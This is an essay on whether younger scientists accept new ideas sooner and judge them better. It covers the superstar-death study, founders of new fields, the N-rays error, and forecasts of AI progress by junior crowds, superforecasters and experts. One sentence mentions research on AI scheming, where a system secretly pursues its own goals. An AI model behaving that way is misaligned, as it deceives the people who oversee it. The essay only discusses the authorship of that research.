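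The most direct test is in the 2015 draft. Azoulay and colleagues looked up each related article's authors in a register of medical school faculty and calculated their career lengths, which had a median of 16 years. They then counted papers by teams above and below that median separately and found that the star's death had about the same effect on both. The published article leaves this test out and says only that the entrants were "not necessarily novice scientists". Most of the entrants had published little or nothing in the sub-field before. Most were also not yet famous, although scientists who would later join the National Academies or win a Howard Hughes appointment were over-represented among them.

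The test misses many of the youngest people in a laboratory, because the register includes students and junior researchers only if they later obtained a faculty post. The people it misses might have brought in some of the new ideas. Still, nothing in the study suggests that fields open up because young people take them over. The typical newcomer had already published, but in other sub-fields.

The stars' ages fit Planck's view even less well. If old scientists hold their fields back, the biggest change should follow the deaths of the oldest. Non-collaborators published 11.4% more papers when the star had died before 61 and 0.9% more when the star had died at 61 or older. That difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that eminent scientists become more of an obstacle with age. Perhaps outsiders had already stopped being afraid of the older stars.

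The study also doesn't show that the outsiders were right. It counts papers, grants and citations, and a mistaken idea can be cited often. Science as a whole didn't become more productive. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the dead scientist's sub-field replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

The team grew more cautious over time about what to conclude from its findings. In *One superstar funeral at a time* (2018), Azoulay and Graff-Zivin wrote that stars tend to hold their position "a bit too long". Azoulay told Lab Manager, in *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, that the conclusion "is not that stars are bad", only that they may stay too long. In the published article, the team calls the effect on society ambiguous and declines to recommend any policy.

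### Senior researchers who dismissed AI risk

People in AI safety can use Planck's principle to tell a flattering story, in which they had the right idea early, professors blocked it, and those professors will eventually die or retire. Part of this is accurate. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

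But AI safety became respectable without the field's leading scientists having to die first. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in public, which Planck said opponents of a new truth don't do. Because they now disagree with LeCun, a student who wants to work on AI risk can find an eminent scientist on either side, and it would be hard to say which of them is keeping the student out.

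People worried about AI could also do their work without professors' approval. An American life scientist turned down by the NIH has few other sources of comparable funding. AI safety had private donors from early on, and built its own institutes, training programmes and forums. Dismissive professors therefore couldn't stop the work, though they may have delayed its acceptance at universities.

The study's findings give further reasons to doubt the parallel. The newcomers in biology brought fresh methods to questions that researchers in the sub-field already cared about, whereas the early writers on AI risk asked whether the field should pursue its goal at all. The effect was also about half as large, and not statistically significant, in sub-fields that were busy before the star died, and machine learning has been one of the busiest fields. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results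 may not apply to industrial research, or to sciences that depend on very expensive equipment, where they would expect insiders to take over. Much of AI research is now done in industry and depends on such equipment.

Even if eminent researchers did deter people from working on AI risk, that would be little evidence about whether the risk is real, because eminent scientists also deter cranks.

### AI safety's own gatekeepers

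AI safety has its own founders and funders, and they may discourage outsiders in the same way. Transformer reports that since January 2024 one funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to transformative AI. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) A small circle of donors also pays for much of the training for new researchers, including the MATS program. METR, which tests the most advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. In the San Francisco Bay Area, many researchers have close friends or partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company.

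The AI safety community resembles the fields of biology that fewer newcomers entered. Its funding is concentrated, its members work with each other's colleagues, and much of its discussion takes place on its own sites. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said that applicants he already knew were much easier to deal with because he had to vet strangers.

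This can happen without anyone being hostile to outsiders. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Similarly, most of the biologists in the study had no formal power to keep anyone out.

Gatekeepers can also influence what people work on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". This field tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. He attributes the enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. Even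 if Hendrycks is wrong about the research, he may be right that a few people's opinions steered a lot of money and effort towards it.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) explains why this could mislead people in the field. Researchers who share techniques, assumptions, data and colleagues will tend to get results that agree, and they may take the agreement as a sign that they are right. A paper that Transformer quotes makes a similar complaint about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. It says that a small, overlapping group of authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour.

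The study counted as outsiders only people who had never written a paper with the star. A student who joins AI safety through a fellowship and publishes with a well-known mentor would count as a collaborator. So the field could double in size every few years without admitting many outsiders in this sense, and the fact that most people in it arrived within the last five years doesn't show that it is open. Finding out would require counting the papers by people who have never written with the field's leading figures or taken money from its main funders, and seeing whether that number rises when a prominent person moves on to other work, which nobody seems to have done.

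In AI safety, the closest equivalent of the study's newcomers would be the mid-career professionals who struggle to get hired, not the 23-year-olds who run student groups. The best modern evidence for Planck's principle therefore supports letting in a 45-year-old from another field more than it supports favoring the young, though people often quote Planck for that purpose.

The youth of AI safety's leaders doesn't protect the field from gatekeeping, since the biologists whose deaths opened up their sub-fields tended to be the younger ones. It also means that most of the field's leaders are decades from retirement. In 2015 Azoulay and colleagues listed remedies that don't depend on anyone leaving, including a cap on funding per laboratory, extra credit for first-time applicants, and reviewers who don't know whose work they are judging. They left the list out of the published article, where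 they note that gatekeeping may help a new field because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. AI safety is new enough for that defence to apply, but the defence will weaken as the field ages.

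## Whether younger scientists accept new ideas sooner, and whether they are right to

The study of what happened after eminent biologists died doesn't show whether individual scientists resist new ideas more as they age. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier thought they did. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *Age and science*, he wrote that people who have long seen nature in one way "rise only with difficulty to new ideas". He put his hopes in the young, and in mathematicians and physicists, who could come to his chemistry fresh at any age. But he was too pessimistic about his colleagues. According to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within years once it explained the main facts, and Joseph Priestley, who held out, was an exception.

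Most research on age in science is about how readily scientists adopt new ideas or how good they are at producing them. These are different traits, and a scientist can have both without being good at telling which ideas are true. Anyone deciding how far to trust a young community needs to know how good its judgement is, but researchers have studied this much less.

### Darwin, economic history and plate tectonics

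Hull, Tessner and Diamond's 1978 paper in *Science* is the best-known test of Planck's principle on individuals. It examined what 78 British scientists wrote about the evolution of species in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Later writers disagree about what it found. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, reports that age had no influence on acceptance. Others say that the scientists who rejected evolution were about ten years older than those who accepted it, and that the study confirms Planck's principle.

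These accounts are closer than they look, because a ten-year gap between averages can go with a weak relationship. If a share *p* of the scientists accepted the theory, the two groups' average ages differ by *d* years, and ages have a standard deviation of *σ*, then age accounts for

*p*(1 − *p*)(*d*/*σ*)²

of the variation in acceptance. Suppose that three quarters accepted evolution and that the standard deviation was 15 years. A ten-year gap would then account for about 8% of the variation. Someone who knew only the scientists' ages could have guessed their opinions a little better than chance, but not much.

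A later test gave a similar figure. Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, classified 117 economic historians by whether they had adopted cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. Those born later were more likely to have adopted it, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation. Even that may exaggerate the effect of ageing, because many of the younger historians could have learned the method as students and never had to give up an older one. The difference would then be partly a cohort effect. Diamond also tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory in economics, but the acceptors on his list had been between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so they provided little evidence about whether older economists resisted it.

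Messeri's 1988 study of plate tectonics found that older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones, the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. One possible reason is that senior scientists with secure posts can back a controversial theory without risking their careers. People who expect younger scientists to be bolder usually argue that senior scientists have more reputation to lose. Both arguments are plausible, and which one matters more may depend on how a field hires and promotes people.

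The geologists who accepted plate tectonics early were right, but Xavier Le Pichon, who helped develop the theory at the start of his career, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that most of his colleagues adopted it before it had been demonstrated. A few major observations seemed to contradict it, and geologists put them aside until somebody could explain them. A cautious geologist who held out for a few more years may therefore have judged the evidence reasonably, even though the theory turned out to be right.

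### Trying out new topics

Historians have only a few scientific revolutions to study, but economists can look for openness to new ideas in millions of ordinary papers. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles. They listed the phrases of up to three words in titles and abstracts, found when each first appeared, and counted how often researchers used it afterwards. The most popular was "polymerase chain reaction", a way of copying DNA, which appeared in more than 176,000 articles. They counted a paper as trying out a new idea if it was one of the early papers to use a phrase that later became popular.

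Younger researchers' papers were more likely to use new ideas, especially in the first 10 to 15 years of a career, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). A 38-year-old may therefore still count as young. The most adventurous papers had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced laboratory head as last author. AI safety has plenty of people who could be first authors but is short of people who could be last authors, as employers complained in interviews with MATS.

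The method can't show whether young researchers choose well among new ideas, because it counts only the ideas that caught on. For example, one researcher might write ten papers on ten new ideas, only one of which becomes popular. Another might write one paper on that same idea and nine on familiar topics. They would get the same score, though the first was far less selective. Nature's *Young scientists go for fresh ideas* (2015) also noted that the method measures willingness to work on new topics, not creativity.

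In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans measured openness to new ideas by the age of the works scientists cited. They studied 1.1 million scholars with careers of at least twenty years. The average reference was about eight years old at the start of a career and about twelve after forty years. The difference between some fields was larger, with references averaging 12.7 years old in mathematics and 7.1 in computer science.

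Cui and colleagues found that scientists' references get older from the beginning of their careers, but *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors' references start getting older only when the professors are about 41. If the 2008 paper is right, a 25-year-old would have no advantage over a 38-year-old in keeping up with the literature.

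Cui and colleagues also argue that older scientists actively resist new work. They used a language model to classify 236 million citations, and found that critical ones went disproportionately to authors with shorter careers than the critic's. Over thirty years of a scientist's career, the share of their papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15%. However, they counted every citation that contrasts or compares as critical, even one that only put a paper's results beside those of a newer method. Some of the real criticism was presumably also correct.

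Staying at the same institution or on the same topic may affect scientists' openness to new ideas as much as ageing does. Scientists who moved to new institutions, changed topics or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than those who didn't. In *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), scientists who kept exploring different fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, while specialists became less innovative. People who like new things may be more likely to move, so moving didn't necessarily cause the difference.

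### Producing new ideas

There are good arguments for expecting either beginners or experts to produce more new ideas. As Baten (2025) explains, people must train longer to reach a field's frontier as its knowledge grows, which puts beginners at a disadvantage. But beginners are less attached to existing theories and more willing to take intellectual risks.

Scientists tend to do their prize-winning work in early middle age. Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011), in *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, found that the 96 scientists who won Nobel prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010 did that work at an average age of 41. They were worried that first-time recipients of National Institutes of Health grants in 2008 were 42 on average. But the Nobel average doesn't show that scientists are most productive at 41. If more scientists are working at 41 than at 61,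 more discoveries will come from 41-year-olds even if each scientist is equally likely to make one.

An older scientist can also be at an earlier career stage than a younger one. When Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, Crick was 36 and still a doctoral student, because the Second World War had interrupted his studies. Watson was more than ten years younger and already had his doctorate.

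Cui, Wu and Evans, this time with Yiling Lin, published the largest recent study in *Science* in May 2026. It covers 12.5 million scholars and uses citations to measure how new an idea is. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) summarises the results. As scientists get further from their first publication, they make more links between previously unconnected work but produce less work that replaces established ideas. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

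To measure replacement, Cui and colleagues used the disruption index. Say that *i* later papers cite a given paper but none of its references, *j* cite both, and *k* cite only the references. The paper's score is

(*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

A disruption score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it cites. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 with only three citations, two of which ignore its references. Using the team's own data, they found that the most "disruptive" countries in science were Iraq and Nigeria, where more than half of the articles scored above zero, compared with 26.9% in China. Scientists in all three countries had been publishing for just over five years on average, so something other than career age or brilliance must affect the score.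 Perhaps researchers in small or poorly funded systems cite differently.

Larrègue and Gingras also dispute the study's claim that American scientists began to cite older work because, after 1994, universities could no longer force them to retire. The difference between American and British references was significant in only two years and came to about four months. References had been getting older in both countries long before the change.

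The decline with age itself seems better supported. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tested four other citation indices and found that all of them fell over scientists' careers, especially those most like the disruption index. Younger scientists' papers probably change what later papers cite, but it is less clear how often this is because their ideas are better.

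Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, came closer to measuring quality by looking for papers that displaced earlier work and were not quickly displaced themselves. In a sample of 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years, the chance that a paper met both conditions rose from about 1% at the start of a career to 2.2% by the fortieth year. Older scientists displaced earlier work less often, but the papers that did so were less likely to be quickly displaced.

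In computer science and mathematics, however, the chance fell over a career. These are the fields closest to AI, so the finding gives some support to young AI researchers. But it concerns people who began publishing over 40 years ago, and may not apply to researchers who learned on today's systems.

Lasting influence doesn't show that an idea is true, either. Among papers with similar disruption scores, those by senior scientists got more citations, social media attention and grants. An idea may last partly because its author is famous, and citation counts don't separate that effect from the effect of its being right.

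Reputation may also affect who adopts an idea. In biomedicine, according to *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, researchers close to an innovator in the professional network took up young innovators' ideas the most, while more distant researchers preferred those of mid-career innovators. A community with few mid-career members may therefore find it harder to persuade outsiders to adopt its ideas, however good they are.

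### The students who took up neural networks

The closest precedent for AI safety is the history of neural networks, AI systems that learn from data instead of following programmed rules. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers argued that neural networks were fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people in the world still worked on them. The field became respectable in the 1980s and had several thousand researchers by the end of the decade. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI.

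Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, examined who entered the field of neural networks early. In February 1990 they sent a questionnaire to researchers who had published in the field in the previous two years, and 720 replied, a response rate of 38%. They classified the quarter who had entered the field earliest as pioneers and compared them with the rest. To study the effect of being a student, they narrowed the sample to 377 people at universities, 95 of whom were pioneers.

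Nearly 70% of these pioneers had started working on neural networks as students, compared with about 54% of the later entrants. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred samples. The pioneers who started as students were 24 on average when they began, and the other pioneers were 34. Both groups were young, although the second already had about eight years of professional experience.

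Rappa and Debackere were cautious about this result because they could survey only people who were still in the field. The pioneers who had started after graduating were about ten years older than those who had started as students, so more of them may have retired. If 54% of the early entrants had really been students, there would have been 1.17 students for every graduate, but among the pioneers who replied there were about 2.3. Graduates would therefore have to be only half as likely as students to have stayed and answered the survey. Retirement alone probably wouldn't explain such a large difference, since someone who entered at 34 in 1970 was only 54 in 1990, but people also leave fields for other reasons.

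Pioneers' motives set them apart from later entrants, and differed little between students and non-students. Pioneers cared more about how interesting the subject was, and less about funding, recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and how fast the field was growing. Whether or not they were students, pioneers planned to stay for more than ten years and later entrants for two to five.

Youth alone therefore doesn't make a student who joins AI safety in 2026 like the pioneers of neural networks. The field now has fellowships, employers, famous supporters and thousands of applicants, so its new members are more like the people who entered neural network research later. Someone who joined AI safety in 2005, whatever their age, is more like the pioneers.

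The study also looked at a field whose ideas turned out to be right. Rappa and Debackere chose neural networks because the opportunity came up, but only after the field had become fashionable. Students may have been just as prominent in fields that went nowhere, but researchers don't survey the pioneers of those fields.

### Who founds new fields

People in AI safety have argued about whether their field's young founders were typical. On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had asked whether the people who joined later could have founded the field themselves. A commenter who had gone into cryptography as a young man asked why nobody with credentials and connections had started the field after the computer science professor Vernor Vinge published a famous essay on superhuman AI in 1993, and why it fell to "a bunch of kids/students" instead.

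Ngo wasn't surprised. He thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older people are more shaped by existing ideas and have more to lose, and these disadvantages outweigh their expertise and resources. The commenter replied that every field that came to mind had much more established founders, and named cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory, but acknowledged that these were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety, at least at first. Someone else pointed out that Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, had been quite young.

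Separating age from position resolves part of this disagreement. The table gives the founders' approximate ages when they published their founding work. Decision theory has no separate row because it shares its standard founding text with game theory.

| Field | Founders and approximate ages | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation, 1936 | Alonzo Church, 32; Alan Turing, 24 | Professor; junior fellow of a Cambridge college |
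| Game theory, 1944 | John von Neumann, 40; Oskar Morgenstern, 42 | Professors |
| Algorithmic information theory, 1960s | Ray Solomonoff, 33; Andrey Kolmogorov, 62; Gregory Chaitin, 19 | Independent researcher; leading Soviet mathematician; student |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | Whitfield Diffie, 32; Martin Hellman, 31; Ralph Merkle, 24 | Researcher; professor; graduate student |

Six of the ten were 32 or younger, and von Neumann had proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928, at 24, so Ngo is closer to the truth about age. But most of the ten had positions at good universities or were studying at one, which fits the commenter's view of outsiders better than Ngo's. *Youth and scientific innovation* (Rappa and Debackere, 1992) quotes Thomas Kuhn's claim that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". Kuhn's version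 covers more cases than either of the others because it includes middle-aged newcomers as well as students.

The exchange can't settle whether AI safety is right, because everyone in it named only successful fields. Even if young people founded 80% of successful fields, they might also have founded 80% of the failures, in which case we could infer nothing about a new field's prospects from its founder's youth. For the same reason, the commenter's examples can't show that a founder's youth counts against a new field.

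### When the enthusiasts were wrong

Older scientists can also be enthusiastic about mistaken ideas. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected 53-year-old physicist in Nancy, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The evidence was mostly slight changes in the brightness of a spark or a faintly glowing surface, which observers judged by eye in a darkened room. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect, including Augustin Charpentier, a professor at Nancy in his early fifties, and Jean Becquerel, a physicist in his mid-twenties.

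In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood, who was 36, visited Blondlot's laboratory, where observers were reporting evidence of N-rays, which do not exist. In the dark, he secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, and the observers went on reporting the same results.

The believers ranged in age from their twenties to their fifties, but nearly all were French and many knew each other, which is a better clue to the mistake than their ages. Cold fusion, another famous error, also came from senior scientists. Martin Fleischmann was 61 and Stanley Pons was 45 when they announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature.

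These cases show only that decades of experience don't reliably prevent this kind of error. They don't show that older scientists are more gullible. An eminent physicist's mistake becomes famous because other people take it seriously at first, while usually only a supervisor hears about a student's.

People can also accept a true theory for bad reasons, and a survey of their opinions would still count them as right. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, warned in 1880 that new truths tend to "begin as heresies and to end as superstitions" (quoted in Today in Science History). He thought that in another twenty years the new generation might accept the *Origin of Species* with as little reflection as many of his contemporaries had rejected it.

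### What acceptance and rejection are worth

Suppose one new idea in ten is true, and young scientists accept 60% of the true ideas and 40% of the false ones. Suppose older scientists are more sceptical, and accept 30% of the true ideas and 10% of the false ones. Of 1,000 new ideas, 100 would be true and 900 false, giving the following results.

| | True ideas | False ideas | Chance that the idea is true |
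|---|---|---|---|
| A young scientist accepts | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| An older scientist accepts | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| A young scientist rejects | 40 | 540 | 6.9% |
| An older scientist rejects | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |

Younger scientists accept twice as many true new ideas as older scientists do, but also four times as many false ones, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that an idea is true. An idea's chance of being true rises from 10% to 14% when a younger scientist accepts it, and to 25% when an older one does.

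A young scientist's rejection, by contrast, is slightly stronger evidence than an older scientist's. It lowers the chance that the idea is true from 10% to 6.9%, while an older scientist's rejection lowers it to 8.0%. This is because older scientists reject nearly everything, including most of the true ideas, whereas young scientists accept most new ideas.

Counting correct answers would hide this. The older scientists are right about 840 of the 1,000 ideas and the younger ones about 600, but someone who rejected every idea without reading it would be right about 900.

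AI safety's defenders and critics are often thinking of a different case, in which the young accept an idea and their elders reject it. If the two groups judge independently, this will happen to 42 of the 100 true ideas (60% of 70%) and 324 of the 900 false ones (40% of 90%). Such an idea has an 11.5% chance of being true, barely above the 10% we started with. On these numbers, a generational split is almost no evidence either way. The finding that junior AI researchers worried more about AI in 2022 would therefore be very weak evidence about the risk, even if it reflects openness to a new idea.

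All of these rates are invented, and different ones would change the result. If older scientists accepted 10% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, their acceptance would be no evidence that an idea is true. A group's acceptance is stronger evidence the more often it accepts true ideas relative to false ones, and we can't infer that from how readily it accepts new ideas overall.

The studies of Darwin and plate tectonics show only how readily scientists accept true ideas, since both theories were right. Packalen and Bhattacharya counted only ideas that became popular. To measure how readily scientists of different ages accept false ideas, researchers would need a list of ideas drawn up while they were still new, including the ones that later failed, with a record of who accepted each one at the time and how old they were. Old grant applications might supply the ideas, and referees' reports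 might supply some of the judgements. Researchers could also use projects that repeat published experiments and ask scientists beforehand to predict which results will hold up. If the organisers recorded each person's age, career experience and time in the field, they could calculate how often each group accepts true findings and how often it accepts false ones.

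## Whether experience improves forecasts about AI

If inexperience distorts the AI safety community's views, more experienced people should have made better forecasts about AI, at least on questions where experience helps.

### When experience builds good judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions under which experience produces reliable intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some signs reliably go with what happens next, and the person needs plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were usually right, so they were surprised to agree. Nurses who can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test comes back meet both conditions. Stock pickers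 fail the first, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

Experience seems to make little difference in long-term political forecasting. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected experts' forecasts for years and found that, over the long term, they were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock reported in his 2005 book that experts with many years of experience did about as well as those with few. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the task than to the experts because, they argue, nobody can predict large historical developments far ahead. If so, a 55-year-old diplomat will probably do no better than a graduate at predicting what the world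 will look like in 2050.

They also warn that expertise is usually patchy. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud, yet feel equally confident about both. Similarly, a machine learning researcher often finds out within days whether an experiment worked, but has to wait 20 years to check a 20-year forecast, so a 40-year career has time for only two such forecasts in succession.

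The AI questions that best meet the conditions are about next year's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Scores have followed fairly steady trends, and forecasters can check their predictions within a year. AI companies' revenue also gives yearly feedback, though over a shorter history. Polls give frequent feedback on public opinion, and political professionals can learn from decades of them. There is no feedback yet on predictions about when AI will surpass people at everything, or whether it will kill them.

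On this account, age matters less than how many similar forecasts a person has made and checked. Few people have much practice forecasting even benchmark results. All five benchmarks in the survey described next came out in 2024, so nobody of any age had followed them for more than a few months.

### What a junior crowd predicted for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, invited people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 people took part. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the participants as "pretty junior". 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. That makes about 245 people with up to five years, 60 with more, and 115 with none.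 These figures cover only experience in AI, so some of the last group may have had long careers in other fields.

Their views were close to those of the AI safety community. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
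|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
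| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters correctly expected large gains on every benchmark. Their predicted gains were 94% of the actual gains on RE-Bench, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench, but about a quarter too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some underestimated the Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

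The near-perfect forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, and the 40% came from combining the two sets of forecasts.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, but that rating rose too. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. Superforecasters and biology experts made much the same mistake in another study, so greater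 experience did not prevent it.

About a third of forecasters gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, almost exactly the expected share. For revenue and public concern, only 65% did. The forecasters seem to have judged their uncertainty about the technology well but been overconfident about its effects on society, though only two questions covered those effects.

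People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people with later dates, but were about as accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, against +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that size would arise by chance about four times in ten. A short timeline was therefore not a sign of either good or bad judgement about benchmarks.

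### How more experienced groups did

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events.

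On four questions about AI's progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

Those results seem to favour knowledge of the subject, but superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the questions about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but experts did so by more. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about the technology in both fields, which made their errors smaller on AI but larger on climate.

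The tournament isn't directly comparable with the AI Digest survey. The tournament's participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and looked up to three years ahead, while AI Digest's participants looked one year ahead, at a time when rapid progress was easier to see.

The panel of more than 300 experts whose AGI forecasts appeared earlier offers a closer comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports its first results. The panel includes many senior people (41 of its 76 computer scientists are professors), along with economists, policy specialists and a separate group of superforecasters. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. When the organisers compared professions question by question, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

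Several of the panel's forecasts already look too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, by 2030. The top score was already 53% at the end of 2025, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table gives other examples from the panel and from a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

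| Who made the forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most panel members | Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters on the panel | OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
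| Median expert on the panel, spring 2026 | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long it takes a person | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. They see models before release but also have a financial interest in sounding confident, neither of which has much to do with age. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who was 70 at the time, was one of the few people who foresaw the advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist in his mid-fifties, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

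Some members of the AI safety community also overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They had co-written *AI 2027* and were grading their own work, but its predictions were specific enough for others to grade too.

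One of the panel's best-known results is a forecast of how its members would vote, not of how likely they thought rapid progress was. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, objected that this confused a vote share with a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The institute has since corrected the wording.

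The panel's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' average rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had in the 2022 tournament, and they seem to have adjusted more since.

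### What the scores show about experience

Nobody seems to have published any of these groups' scores by age. AI Digest could compare its roughly 245 forecasters with up to five years' experience in AI with the 60 who had more, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't make this comparison. The available comparisons are therefore between whole groups, which differ in many other ways and mostly answered different questions.

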